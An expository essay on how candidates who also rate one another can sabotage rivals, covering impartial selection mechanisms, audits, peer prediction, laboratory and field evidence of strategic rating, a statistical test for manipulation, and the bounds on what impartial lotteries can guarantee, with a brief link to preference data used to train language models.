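# Self-interested raters in peer ranking and impartial selection, and what the remedies offer for AI preference data

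## Why raters who are also candidates have a reason to lie

In a peer mechanism, the candidates for a prize, rank or grade also supply the reports that decide it. Conference organisers use one when they ask authors to review each other's papers, as do teachers who let students grade their classmates and aid agencies that ask villagers which households are poorest. They ask candidates because candidates often know one another's work or circumstances better than any outsider does, but each candidate also wants to win.

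Three people, a, b and c, compete for one prize. Each may nominate any of the others, the person with the most nominations wins, and a coin toss settles a tie. In a's honest opinion, both b and c deserve the prize, while b would choose c and c would choose b. If everyone votes honestly, b and c tie with two nominations each, so c wins half the time. If c withdraws the nomination of b, c wins outright by two nominations to one.

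But b can reason the same way. If both withdraw their nominations, they tie again at one each and a coin toss decides, so neither has gained anything. Still, each does better by withdrawing, whatever the other does. Withdrawing raises c's chance of winning from a half to certainty if b is honest, and from zero to a half if b withdraws too. If b and c instead both move their nominations to a, whom they consider harmless, then a has two nominations to their one each and wins a prize that nobody thought a deserved. Rating a rival below one's honest opinion to improve one's own standing is called sabotage, and people do commit it when real prizes are at stake.

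Banning votes for oneself does not help, since nobody in the example voted for themselves. Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, give the general reason that my vote doesn't change my own score but does change other people's, and so changes my position relative to them. They also show that no tie-breaking rule prevents this. Suppose everyone in a group receives exactly one nomination, and call whoever the tie-breaking rule picks Ann. If Ann moves her vote to Bob, he has two nominations and she loses. So if Ann honestly favours Bob, she can win by naming somebody else.

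When raters give grades, leaving out self-assessments can even reverse a ranking that they all agree on. Suppose A is a generous marker who gives himself a 10 and B a 9, while B is stricter and gives A a 7 and herself a 6. Both rate A higher, but without the self-assessments, B has a 9 and A has a 7.

*Manipulation and peer mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2024), a survey of this literature, sorts peer mechanisms by what the raters submit. A nomination picks out one or more peers, a ranking puts peers in strict order, and a grade gives each peer a number. The more detailed forms require raters to know more, and a rater who can only tell the worthy from the unworthy has little use for a hundred-point scale. All three forms carry the same temptation to mark down a rival, whether by leaving them off the ballot, putting them last, or giving them a four instead of an eight. The closest rival is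 the best target, since pushing down somebody who was never going to win achieves nothing. Lies are probably hardest to detect in grades, because taking off a point here and there looks like strict marking.

Whether a liar can be caught also depends on the kind of information being reported. A student's exam script has a correct mark under the marking scheme, and an instructor can work it out. This makes it possible to catch a liar, though not easily, because honest people make mistakes too. Whether an account on a social network is interesting is an opinion, so two users who disagree may both be honest, and there is no correct answer to check them against. Olckers and Walsh put a third kind of information between these, where the raters would agree among themselves but the organiser has no way to check, as when neighbours know who in the village most needs help.

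### Impartial and strategyproof rules

The idea of an impartial rule comes from a 2008 paper by de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman on partners who divide a surplus. Each partner reports who contributed what, and no partner's report may affect that partner's own share. Holzman and Moulin applied the idea to prizes. They assume that raters have a selfish interest in winning and a separate, disinterested opinion about who should win if they don't. The task is to collect that opinion without letting the selfish interest influence what raters report.

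Write $x_i$ for rater $i$'s nomination, $x_{-i}$ for everyone else's, and $\varphi$ for the rule that turns nominations into a winner. The rule is impartial if, for every rater $i$, every pair of possible nominations $x_i$ and $x_i'$, and every $x_{-i}$,

$$\varphi(x_i, x_{-i}) = i \iff \varphi(x_i', x_{-i}) = i.$$

In words, changing my ballot must not change whether I win. If the rule involves chance, my probability of winning must stay the same, and if the result is a ranking, my rank must stay the same. Simple vote-counting fails this test, as we saw with c.

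A rule is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by reporting something other than the truth. *Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) requires this even when a rater knows everybody else's ballot. It also assumes that a rater gets a utility of one from being selected and zero otherwise. Under that assumption, a rule is strategyproof exactly when it is impartial. Suppose two possible ballots gave rater c different chances of winning. If c's honest opinion matched the ballot with the lower chance, c would gain by casting the other, so the rule would not be strategyproof. A strategyproof rule must therefore give c the same chance whichever ballot c casts, which is impartiality. Conversely, if c's chance is the same for every ballot, c cannot gain by lying.

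Impartiality and strategyproofness are no longer equivalent once raters care about anything besides their own win, because strategyproofness depends on what the raters want and impartiality depends only on the rule. Suppose c's sister is one of the candidates. An impartial rule stops c from helping c, but c may still gain by lying to help the sister. Conversely, plain vote-counting is not impartial, but it gives b and c no reason to lie if each would be just as pleased by the other's victory as by their own.

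Alon and colleagues defend their assumption as the limiting case of raters who give their own selection great weight and the rest of the result very little. That seems fair when strangers compete for a valuable prize, but less so among friends or where the rater has a favourite. Moulin's (2010) lecture slides, *Impartial decision making among peers*, include the case of a biased jury, whose members want one of their own camp to win. Since these jurors have a selfish interest in which camp wins, an organiser can hope to collect opinions undistorted by self-interest only about who is best within each camp.

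Even where the assumption holds, impartiality removes a reason to lie without giving raters a reason to tell the truth. Holzman and Moulin point out that in the game an impartial rule sets up, every strategy of every player is dominant. So c's chances of winning are the same whether c nominates a, nominates b or picks a name at random, and whether c spent a day or a minute on b's work. Even a lottery that ignores all the ballots is impartial. Olckers and Walsh add that honest reporting is then only one of many equilibria, some of them bad. The prize may go to someone whom no rater honestly supports, and no rater has a reason to change their ballot.

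Much of the theory assumes that indifferent raters will be honest. Fischer and Klimm (2013), in *Optimal Impartial Selection*, think it often reasonable to expect people to name the candidate they believe deserving, as long as they cannot affect their own chances. That may hold when an honest ballot takes a minute. The assumption looks weaker when judging well is hard work, and weaker still when somebody offers the rater a favour, because an indifferent rater loses nothing by accepting. Olckers and Walsh give the example of an agency that pays out aid whenever a household claims to be poor and its neighbour agrees. The scheme is impartial because the neighbour's answer doesn't affect the neighbour's own aid, but a rich household can still give the neighbour a share of the money for agreeing.

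### Three families of remedy

Impartial rules are one family of remedies. The simplest draws one person by lot and lets that person choose the winner from among the others. In the opening example, c wins whenever b is drawn, and half the time when a is drawn, because a likes b and c equally. So c's chance of winning is $\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{6} = \frac{1}{2}$, and c can't change it, since c's ballot counts only when c can't win. The lottery happens to reproduce the honest result here, but in a group of fifty it would discard forty-nine opinions. A partition mechanism discards less. It splits the candidates into groups and lets only raters outside a group judge it. Every impartial rule has to ignore some information or sometimes pass over the best-supported candidate, and theorists measure the loss by comparing the winner's support with that of the most supported candidate.

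Audits leave the rater's influence in place and are meant to catch abuse of it. An agency might investigate only when reports clash, such as when I say I am poor and my neighbour says I am rich, and punish whoever lied. If everyone knows each other's circumstances perfectly, the threat may be enough and the agency may never have to investigate. If people can make honest mistakes, a clash no longer proves that anybody lied. In large courses, an instructor can mark a few scripts and have all the students grade them too, without telling them which ones they are, so that a student who marks everyone down risks being caught each time. Audits need a fact to check against and money or time to do the checking.

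The remaining methods reward raters for truthful reports with cash or marks. The obvious scheme rewards a rater for agreeing with the others, but a rater who expects the majority to be wrong then does best by repeating the error. Peer prediction is a more careful version. It also rewards a report by comparing it with other people's reports, without access to the truth, but its designers try to make honesty the best policy even for someone who expects to be in the minority. Olckers and Walsh doubt that such rewards suit pure opinions, since a rater can always claim to have meant what the report said.

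An organiser can combine these remedies. Fischer and Klimm suggested joining an impartial rule to peer prediction, which would address the indifference problem directly, because if a rater's ballot does not affect their own prospects, even a small payment for accuracy could in principle be enough to motivate an accurate ballot. They left the properties of such hybrids for further work. Most research has gone into impartial rules, which make up 37 of the 47 entries in Olckers and Walsh's table of mechanisms, while five use audits and five use rewards. Their list of studies with real participants has only sixteen entries.

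### Comparing two at a time

Raters can also make pairwise comparisons, in which they see two items and pick the better one. Suppose ten raters compare three items, X, Y and Z, and every rater judges every pair. Six of them prefer X to Y and Y to Z, three have the order Y, Z, X, and one has Z, Y, X. Their choices give these wins:

| Wins of | against X | against Y | against Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
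| X | – | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Y | 4 | – | 9 | 13 |
| Z | 4 | 1 | – | 5 |

The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each candidate by how many others it is ranked above, summed over voters. The column of totals shows these scores, and Y comes first even though X beats both Y and Z head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists among the Borda count's known failures that it can pass over an option that beats every other option head to head.

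The Bradley–Terry model treats the same data as a statistical problem. It gives each item $i$ a positive strength $\pi_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

The logarithms of the strengths serve as scores, and the difference between two scores predicts who wins. Zermelo devised the model for chess in 1928, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*). The standard fit picks the strengths that make each item's expected number of wins equal to its actual number. For the table, this gives Y a strength of 1, X about 0.86 and Z about 0.31 (only the ratios matter). The fitted model gives X a 46 per cent chance of beating Y, although X won six of their ten meetings.

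When every pair meets equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks items by total wins, which *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* calls a familiar result. The fit makes each item's expected wins equal its actual wins. A stronger item has a better chance than a weaker one against any common opponent, and is favored when the two meet, so on a balanced schedule it has more expected wins and therefore more actual wins. On an uneven schedule, the ranking can differ from the order of total wins, because an item can collect many wins against weak opponents.

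In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry model still orders the alternatives by their Borda count when raters differ in ways the data do not record. The trick from the three-person vote therefore works here too. Suppose two of the six raters who favour X pretend to prefer Z to Y. Two wins pass from Y to Z, which puts X on top with 12 wins, against 11 for Y and 7 for Z. An auditor who looked only at the comparisons involving X would find nothing wrong, because none of them has changed.

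Developers train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, often by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to those choices. Public leaderboards rank the finished language models using the same kind of choice. Some of the people and models making these choices are interested annotators, meaning that they gain if certain responses, models or behaviours win. This puts them in much the same position as Moulin's biased jurors.

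## Experiments on whether raters mark down their rivals

A low mark from a rival may be sabotage or an honest opinion, and researchers can't tell which from the mark alone. To separate the two, they usually change the prize and see whether the marks change, or compare the rival's marks with those of someone who has nothing to gain.

### The Art Exhibition Game

Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016) changed the prize in *Peer review and competition in the Art Exhibition Game*. In a laboratory, 144 people made art and graded one another's pieces, three at a time. The average score decided how well a piece did. Balietti describes the game as a simplified version of scientific publishing in his article for The Conversation, *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*.

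Some participants competed for a prize that the winners split among themselves. If the prize is £12, two winners take £6 each but three take £4, so each additional winning piece reduces the other winners' shares. Other participants competed for fixed-size prizes that any number of people could win, so another person's success did not reduce what they could earn.

Olckers and Walsh report that participants who had to split the prize gave direct competitors lower scores than other peers, while those who played for fixed prizes scored competitors and other peers about the same. The lack of a gap in the second group makes other explanations less likely. If people simply had a low opinion of the work that competed with theirs, they would have marked it down whatever the prize.

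Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020) point out in *Catch Me if I Can* that when average scores decide the ranking, a rater who cares only about winning should give everybody the lowest possible score. If every rater had done this, direct competitors and other peers would have received the same scores. Their scores differed, so at least some raters gave scores above the minimum.

Balietti and colleagues found that competition also made the art more diverse, but led to more unfair reviews and less agreement between reviewers. Reviewers rejected more pieces, yet the pieces they accepted were no better. Balietti told Times Higher Education that strategic marking had most likely kept out good work. That seems plausible, though some of the disagreement may have been honest, since unusual art is probably harder to judge.

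### Counting envelopes

*Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007) used a task whose output is easier to check than the quality of art. In groups of eight, 160 students spent half an hour completing form letters, addressing envelopes by hand and stuffing them. Each student then counted the envelopes in every rival's box and rated the quality of one envelope from each on a scale from 0 to 1. A US Postal Service letter carrier with no stake in the result did the same for every student.

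Every student earned a dollar per envelope, reduced for poor quality. In some groups the most productive student also won a $25 bonus. In half of these groups an experimenter's assessment alone decided the bonus, and in the other half the seven rivals' assessments also counted. The table shows averages per student, and its last two columns give the number of envelopes multiplied by their quality.

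| Condition | Envelopes made | Letter carrier's assessment | Rivals' assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Bonus, rivals' reports ignored | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Bonus, rivals' reports count | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

Without a bonus, students were if anything slightly generous to one another. When there was a bonus and their reports counted, they credited their rivals with 21 per cent less than the letter carrier did.

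They also marked rivals down in the middle condition, where lying could not earn them anything. That difference is only marginally significant (p = 0.09), but if it is real, it accounts for nearly half of the sabotage in the last condition. Carpenter and colleagues attribute it to an emotional response to competition. This is a problem for impartial rules, which do not remove the wish to see a rival lose.

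Students were much more willing to lie about quality than about numbers. The fitted model predicts that, when a rival had made as many envelopes as the rater, the rater understated the rival's quality by about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error in the count was about a tenth of an envelope, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Students systematically undercounted only rivals who had made more envelopes than they had, and even then they reduced a lead of four envelopes only to three. Reporting zero for everyone would have given a student the best chance of the bonus, but only nine of the roughly 280 reports in that condition put a rival's count at zero.

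Fear of sabotage may have done more harm than the sabotage itself. Students made 2.5 fewer envelopes when their rivals' reports counted towards the bonus than when they didn't. Only 60 per cent of them expected an accurate count, against 88 per cent of students across all conditions. Once Carpenter and colleagues controlled for this expectation, the fall in quality-adjusted output disappeared, which suggests that students worked less because they expected their rivals to cheat them. But they were asked about this at the end of the session, so some who had made little effort may have been excusing themselves. The version of the study published in 2010, for which Olckers and Walsh give a sample of 224 students, likewise concludes that tournaments increase effort only when there is no office politics.

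Raters may prefer to mark down the quality of a rival's work because they can do so without admitting to themselves that it is sabotage. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, studied destructive behaviour in laboratory contests more generally. They found more of it when the gap between the prizes was larger, and less when the experimenters called it "sabotage".

### Colleagues up for the same promotion

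Most of the laboratory evidence comes from students playing for small sums, who may not behave like people whose careers are at stake. In a 2018 experiment by Leibbrandt and colleagues, which Olckers and Walsh list, 200 students each graded three peers. Huang, Shum and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment*, instead studied the records of a Chinese professional service firm, with 7,778 ratings involving 153 employees between 2010 and 2014.

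Every year, employees rated everyone in their department on a scale from 0 to 10. Under the firm's guidelines, employees needed a rating in the top half of their level in the department to be promoted, along with enough attendance, academic qualifications, project experience and time in the job. Colleagues on the same level were therefore rivals, and those who had met the other requirements were the strongest. If everyone rated honestly, meeting those requirements should have raised an employee's rating by the same amount whether or not the rater was a rival.

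Raters from other levels gave an employee 0.17 points more for having met the requirements, while raters on the same level gave 0.33 points less. Most of this difference comes from same-level raters' generosity to unqualified colleagues rather than sabotage of qualified ones. They gave unqualified colleagues 0.44 points more than raters from other levels did, and qualified colleagues only 0.06 points less.

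Huang and colleagues suggest that this generosity may mask the sabotage. It may also be kindness towards struggling colleagues. Raising a weak colleague's rating is not obviously selfish, since it could push the rater, like anyone else, out of the top half. The art experiment could separate strategy from other motives by changing the prize, but this firm's employees worked under the same promotion rules throughout.

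Whatever the motive, lifting weak candidates in a ranking lowers strong ones. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect on promotions by simulating them without the ratings from employees at the same level. The chance of promotion fell for 27 per cent of employees and rose for 25 per cent, and the changes had a standard deviation of about seven percentage points. The average change was only 0.03 percentage points, but this is uninformative because when one person rises in a ranking another has to fall. Dropping any group of raters, honest or not, would cause some of the individual changes.

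Much of this stability probably came from the firm's other raters. Average ratings from other levels correlated at 0.98 with the overall averages, so rivals could do little to change the result. An organisation that relied mainly on direct competitors would lack this protection. Olckers and Walsh also cite an experiment with entrepreneurs in India, whose reports on one another became much less accurate when a business grant depended on those reports.

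### Choosing the right lie

A rater who gives scores needs no skill to sabotage rivals, because lowering their scores can only help. In a ranking, somebody has to come first, and the best way to misreport depends on where the rater's own work stands. Stelmakh and colleagues designed a game to test how well people find the best strategy. They told 55 students in a graduate course on artificial intelligence to manipulate their rankings, so the results measure skill at manipulation but not willingness to do it.

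The game has twenty players, each with a different value from 1 to 20 that stands for the quality of their work. Each player sees the values of four others and ranks them, and the Borda count combines all the rankings. In the first four rounds, the students played against bots that always ranked honestly, and after each round they learned whether their strategy had helped. In the fifth, they played against one another.

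Suppose a player with value 10 has to rank players with values 16, 12, 7 and 2. First place earns 3 points, second 2, third 1 and last 0. The rivals who matter most to the player are the two closest in value, 12 and 7.

A better lie than reversing the true order (2, 7, 12, 16) is to rank the others by their distance from the player, farthest first (2, 16, 7, 12). Reversing the order only swaps the points of the two close rivals, so that 7 gets two and 12 gets one. Ranking by distance gives them one point between them instead of three, and the other points go to one player who is probably too far ahead to catch and another who is too far behind to matter.

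In the first round, half of the players whose strategy the researchers could classify reversed the true order. Across all positions, reversing gains nothing on average, and it hurts players in the lower half because it lifts their closest rivals from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. By the fourth round, only 3 per cent still reversed the order, while 96 per cent ranked by distance.

People can therefore learn to manipulate a ranking quickly if somebody tells them whether each attempt worked. Without that feedback, their lies may hurt them as much as help them, though even a clumsy lie distorts the ranking for everyone else. In the fifth round, 16 per cent of the classified players expected the others to rank by distance and adjusted their own lies to exploit this.

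### A statistical test for sabotage

Stelmakh and colleagues built the game to try out a test for sabotage in rankings. The test checks whether raters' rankings help their own work more than chance would explain. Looking for unusually low marks does not work with rankings, because every ranking of four items uses the same four places. It can also fail with scores, because a careful saboteur can raise some rivals while lowering others.

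The null hypothesis is that no rater's ranking depends on which work is their own. To test it, write $\pi_i$ for the ranking that rater $i$ submits, $A(i)$ for the works that $i$ wrote, and $\Lambda_j$ for the final position of work $j$, where 1 is best. The test statistic is

$$\tau = \sum_i \sum_{j \in A(i)} \Big( \Lambda_j(\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_i, \ldots, \pi_m) - \mathbb{E}\big[\Lambda_j(\pi_1, \ldots, \tilde{\pi}_i, \ldots, \pi_m)\big] \Big),$$

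where $\tilde{\pi}_i$ is a random ordering of the works that $i$ had to rank. For each rater, it takes the position that the rater's own work actually reached and subtracts the position it would have reached on average if the rater had ranked at random. A negative number means that the rater's ranking helped the rater's own work. An honest ranking can do this by luck, so a negative total is not yet evidence of sabotage.

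The test measures how much luck could explain by reshuffling authorship many times. Each reshuffle assigns every rater a different work, one that the rater did not have to rank, and recomputes $\tau$ with the rankings unchanged. If raters ignored their own work, the true $\tau$ should look like the reshuffled values. The test rejects this null hypothesis if the true $\tau$ is lower than about 95 per cent of them.

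The chance of a false alarm is then at most 5 per cent, whatever rule combines the rankings. This guarantee holds only if works are assigned to raters at random and raters' honest errors do not depend on what they submitted. An organiser who has impartial rankings, such as an instructor's, can use them in place of the other raters' rankings when calculating each rater's effect.

The test detects manipulation far more often when it can use those impartial rankings. Stelmakh and colleagues drew 1,000 random groups of twenty from the 55 students and ran the test on each. With the true ranking as a reference, it detected manipulation in 61 and 57 per cent of groups in the first two rounds, 87 per cent in the third and all of them in the fourth. Without a reference, the rate never exceeded 17 per cent, and in two rounds it was below the 5 per cent expected from raising alarms at random. This was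 a hard case for the test because everybody lied at once. The students had chosen lies that work against honest opponents, but the test without a reference checks whether a lie works against the rankings that the others submitted, which were also dishonest.

In the fifth round, even the test with a reference detected manipulation in only 9 per cent of groups. Stelmakh and colleagues attribute this to an unlucky assignment of players to raters, and the test did better in simulations with new random assignments. It also still worked when the reference, an impartial ranking, contained random errors that swapped players three places apart about a quarter of the time.

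The test detects only lies that succeed, so it could miss the students who reversed their rankings for no gain. It also tests all raters together, so it cannot identify a particular liar. Running it also requires knowing which works each rater wants to win. A course instructor knows who wrote what, but an organiser collecting preference data may not know which annotators stand to gain from which model.

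### The missing estimate for conferences

These studies don't show how often conference reviewers mark down papers that compete with their own, and none of the studies with real participants in Olckers and Walsh's list took place at a conference. Simply comparing reviewers who have submitted papers with those who haven't could mislead, since the two groups may differ in experience and in how strictly they mark. Conferences also tend to match papers to reviewers by expertise, so reviewers' rivals are often the people whose work they understand best. A low score may then reflect knowledge as well as self-interest.

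Studies of review quality don't test whether reviewers mark down their rivals. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent fall in the median quality of reviews at major AI and machine learning conferences. It judged the text of each review by how much it covered, whether authors could act on it and whether it referred to specific parts of the paper. It left out the numerical scores, so it would not detect a reviewer who wrote a long, specific and useful review but took a point off a rival's score.

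The envelope experiment suggests looking for that missing point first in ratings of novelty or importance, where it would look like a difference in taste, and then in false claims about a proof. Its size is harder to guess, because students competing for a $25 bonus marked their rivals' work down by a fifth, whereas employees competing for promotion rated their strongest rivals only 0.06 points out of ten lower than other colleagues did.

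## Awarding one prize by the nominations of the candidates

An organiser who uses an impartial rule doesn't need to know how much sabotage to expect, because voters can't change their own chances of winning. However, the prize sometimes goes to somebody with less support than the favourite. For a single prize, theorists have worked out much of this shortfall exactly.

They represent the nominations as a directed graph, in which each candidate is a point and an arrow from $i$ to $j$ means that $i$ nominates $j$. Alon and colleagues had in mind websites that link to one another and people who follow one another on Twitter, as well as committees. Write $d_i(G)$ for the number of arrows that point to candidate $i$ in the graph $G$, and $\Delta(G)$ for the largest such number. If a rule picks $i$ with probability $f_i(G)$, its approximation ratio is

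$$\alpha = \inf_{G:\ \Delta(G)>0} \frac{\sum_i f_i(G)\, d_i(G)}{\Delta(G)}.$$

A ratio of 1/2 means that, for any set of ballots, the winner has on average at least half as many nominations as the most-nominated candidate. Alon and colleagues use the reciprocal, so a ratio of 4 in their work is 1/4 here.

### Rules that leave nothing to chance

If candidates may abstain, a deterministic impartial rule (one that involves no chance) cannot guarantee that the winner has any nominations, even when another candidate does. Suppose A and B nominate each other and nobody else is nominated. At least one of them has to lose, say B. If B then withdraws the nomination of A, B must still lose, so the prize goes to someone with no nominations even though B has one.

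Holzman and Moulin asked whether requiring everyone to nominate exactly one other person would help. They set two modest requirements: a candidate whom everyone else nominates must win, and a candidate with no nominations must never win. They proved that no deterministic impartial rule that always awards the prize meets both.

Their proof turns the rule into a lottery. Suppose a rule did meet both requirements. Shuffle the candidates' names at random, apply the rule, and translate the winner back. The resulting lottery treats all candidates alike, and it is still impartial and still meets both requirements. With four candidates, impartiality then fixes everybody's chances in these four cases:

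| Case | A names | B names | C names | D names | Chances of A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | C | D | A | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| 2 | C | C | A | A | 1/2, 0, 1/2, 0 |
| 3 | B | C | A | A | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0 |
| 4 | B | A | A | A | 3/4, 1/4, 0, 0 |

In case 1 the nominations form a circle, so each candidate has a chance of 1/4. In case 2, A and C are in mirror-image positions and the others have no nominations, so A and C each have a chance of 1/2. Case 3 differs from case 1 only in C's ballot, so C keeps 1/4, and it differs from case 2 only in A's ballot, so A keeps 1/2. D has no nominations, which leaves 1/4 for B. Case 4 differs from case 3 only in B's ballot, so B keeps 1/4. A gets the remaining 3/4, even though everyone else nominated A, who should therefore be certain to win.

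With $n$ candidates, a longer version of the argument gives the unanimous favourite a chance of exactly $(n-1)/n$. A lottery can therefore come close to meeting both requirements. One such lottery draws a voter at random and gives the prize to that voter's nominee, so it fails a unanimous favourite only when it draws the favourite. A deterministic rule cannot come close, because for some sets of nominations it must either choose a person with no nominations or pass over someone with $n-1$ of them. Its ratio is therefore at most $1/(n-1)$.

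Holzman and Moulin's own rules handle the awkward cases by naming a default winner in advance. Under the simplest rule, any other candidate who gets more than half of the ballots wins, and if nobody does, the default candidate wins. The organiser ignores the default candidate's ballot, which makes the rule impartial but denies that candidate a vote. The default candidate may also win without any nominations.

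Holzman and Moulin also designed a fairer version for groups of seven or more, in which the organiser divides the candidates into districts, such as the fields of a science. A candidate with an absolute majority in their own district becomes a local winner. If there are several local winners, the prize goes to the one with the most nominations from everybody who is not a local winner. My ballot can't take away my own local majority, and if I have one, my ballot doesn't count in the final comparison. Unlike Alon and colleagues' partition mechanisms, this rule lets people judge members of their own group. The default candidate can win like anybody else, and wins by default only if no district has a local winner. Holzman and Moulin expect this to be rare when there are many districts and people tend to nominate candidates from their own.

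All these rules require the organiser to know who cast which ballot. Holzman and Moulin proved that a deterministic impartial rule that uses only the vote totals must always choose the same person. If a candidate's ballot counts the same as anyone else's and cannot affect whether that candidate wins, then it cannot affect whether anyone wins. Signed ballots could themselves discourage honesty, because a candidate may hesitate to pass over a powerful colleague.

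### What a lottery can guarantee

No impartial rule, even one that uses a lottery, can guarantee that the winner has on average more than half as many nominations as the most-nominated candidate. An example with two candidates shows this. Suppose A and B nominate each other. One of them, say A, has at most a 1/2 chance of winning. If A then withdraws the nomination of B, A's chance cannot change, because the rule is impartial. A is now the only candidate with a nomination, so the winner has at most half a nomination on average, while A has one.

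Alon and colleagues proposed a lottery whose winner has, on average, at least 1/4 as many nominations as the most-nominated candidate, in a group of any size. A coin toss for each candidate decides whether that person can vote or can win. The prize goes to the eligible candidate with the most nominations from the voters. This is impartial because nobody who can win has a vote.

To see where the 1/4 comes from, suppose the favourite has $\Delta$ nominations. The favourite is eligible with probability 1/2. Each of the $\Delta$ nominators is a voter with probability 1/2, whichever way the favourite's coin falls, so on average $\Delta/2$ of the nominations count. The winner has at least as many nominations from the voters as an eligible favourite does, which gives

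$$\mathbb{E}[\text{winner's nominations}] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\Delta}{2} \;=\; \frac{\Delta}{4}.$$

The lottery really can do this badly. If the whole group makes only one nomination, it counts only when the nominee is eligible and the nominator is a voter, which happens a quarter of the time. Fischer and Klimm showed that this is the only kind of case in which the guarantee is so low. When the favourite has an even number of nominations, the two-group lottery achieves at least

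$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2^{\Delta+2}}\binom{\Delta}{\Delta/2},$$

which is 3/8 for two nominations and about 0.44 for ten. It never guarantees more than 1/2, because however popular the favourite is, the coin makes that person ineligible half the time.

### Going through the candidates in random order

Fischer and Klimm's permutation mechanism reaches 1/2 by counting people's ballots only after they have lost. It puts the candidates in random order and considers them one at a time. The first person leads with a score of zero. At each later turn, the organiser counts the nominations the newcomer received from everyone earlier in the order except the leader. If this count is at least as high as the leader's score, the newcomer takes the lead, and the old leader's ballot is added to the count to give the newcomer's score. Whoever leads at the end wins.

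Suppose that A, B and E nominate C, while C and D nominate B. C is the favourite with three nominations, and B has two. If the random order is D, A, B, E, C, the mechanism runs as follows:

| Turn | Count for the newcomer | Score to match | Leader afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | – | – | D, with 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 | A, with 0 |
| B | 1 (from D) | 0 | B, with 1 |
| E | 0 | 1 | B, with 1 |
| C | 2 (from A and E) | 1 | C, with 3 |

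At the last turn, the organiser ignores B's nomination of C because B is still in the running, then counts it once B has lost.

The favourite, C, loses when the order is C, A, D, B, E. C comes first, when there are no earlier ballots to count, and immediately loses the lead to A. B later takes the lead with nominations from C and D, and keeps it. Over all 120 possible orders, C wins 74 times and B wins 46 times, so the winner averages 2.62 nominations. The two-group lottery averages only 1.91 on the same ballots. Drawing one voter at random averages 2.60, but it does this well only because the group is small.

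The mechanism is impartial because my ballot counts only after I have lost. Nobody looks at it before my turn, and the organiser ignores it while I lead. The organiser counts it only once I fail to take the lead at my turn or somebody takes the lead from me, and after that I can't win.

The permutation mechanism guarantees 1/2 because the winner always has at least as many nominations as anyone else, counting only those from people who come before the nominee in the order. A newcomer who fails to take the lead is at least one nomination short of the leader's score, and the one ballot that the organiser ignored could at most make up that difference. Each of the favourite's $\Delta$ nominators comes before the favourite with probability 1/2, so the favourite has $\Delta/2$ earlier nominations on average, and the winner has at least as many. Since no impartial rule can guarantee more than 1/2,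 the permutation mechanism is as good as possible by this measure.

However, it offers little privacy, because the organiser has to look at the ballots one person at a time. Fischer and Klimm suggest splitting the candidates into $k$ random groups and processing each group's ballots together. This guarantees $(k-1)/2k$, or 0.4 with five groups and 0.45 with ten. They do not know whether every rule has to give up some accuracy for privacy.

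### When nobody may abstain

The ceiling of 1/2 depends on a case in which somebody abstains. Fischer and Klimm showed that if everyone must nominate at least one person, the permutation mechanism guarantees at least 7/12 and no impartial rule can guarantee more than 3/4.

*Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2023) proves that if everyone nominates exactly one person, the permutation mechanism's winner has on average at least 2/3 as many nominations as the favourite, and that this bound is tight. The worst case is a large group in which one candidate has two nominations, one has none and all the others have one each. The mechanism counts both of the favourite's nominations only if both nominators come before the favourite in the order, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise the prize almost always goes to somebody with a single nomination.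 The winner therefore has about $\frac{1}{3}\cdot 2 + \frac{2}{3}\cdot 1 = \frac{4}{3}$ nominations on average, two thirds of the favourite's total.

The guarantee rises towards 3/4 as the favourite's support grows. When the favourite has an even number $\Delta$ of nominations, it is $(3\Delta+2)/(4\Delta+4)$. Suppose that ten people in a group of 100 nominate the same candidate and the other ninety nominate ninety different people. If the prize goes to the nominee of a randomly drawn voter, the winner has an average of 1.9 nominations. Under the permutation mechanism, the average is at least 7.3.

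Cembrano and colleagues also raised the guarantee for single nominations from 2/3 to 2105/3147 (about 0.669) by combining the permutation mechanism with a version of a rule that sometimes rewards the runner-up. They showed that no impartial rule can guarantee more than 76/105 (about 0.724) in groups of every size. The previous ceiling, from Fischer and Klimm, was 35/48 (about 0.729). Fischer and Klimm had also claimed that their bounds were exact for groups of up to nine, but the newer bounds disprove this. These differences matter mainly to theorists, since few organisers would adopt a more complicated lottery to raise the guarantee by a fifth of a percentage point.

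### Favourites with strong support

The permutation mechanism still loses about a quarter of the possible support when a very popular favourite faces many rivals who each have half as many nominations. If the favourite comes early in the order, most of their supporters haven't had their turn yet, and a rival wins the prize.

Bousquet, Norin and Vetta, in *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* (2014), avoid this by considering popular candidates last. Their slicing mechanism first draws a random sample of people and uses their nominations to estimate how much support everyone else has. It sorts the people outside the sample into slices of roughly equal estimated support and goes through them from the least to the most popular. After each slice, the provisional leader is the person with the most nominations from people already eliminated. When the mechanism reaches the strongest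 candidates, it can use the ballots of almost everybody else.

For any small shortfall $\varepsilon$, there is a number $M_\varepsilon$ such that the mechanism achieves a ratio of at least $1-\varepsilon$ whenever the favourite has at least $M_\varepsilon$ nominations. This number doesn't depend on the size of the group, but Bousquet and colleagues did not try to keep it small. Impartiality therefore sacrifices very little when support for the favourite is strong enough, but the result doesn't establish that a typical prize committee is large enough to benefit.

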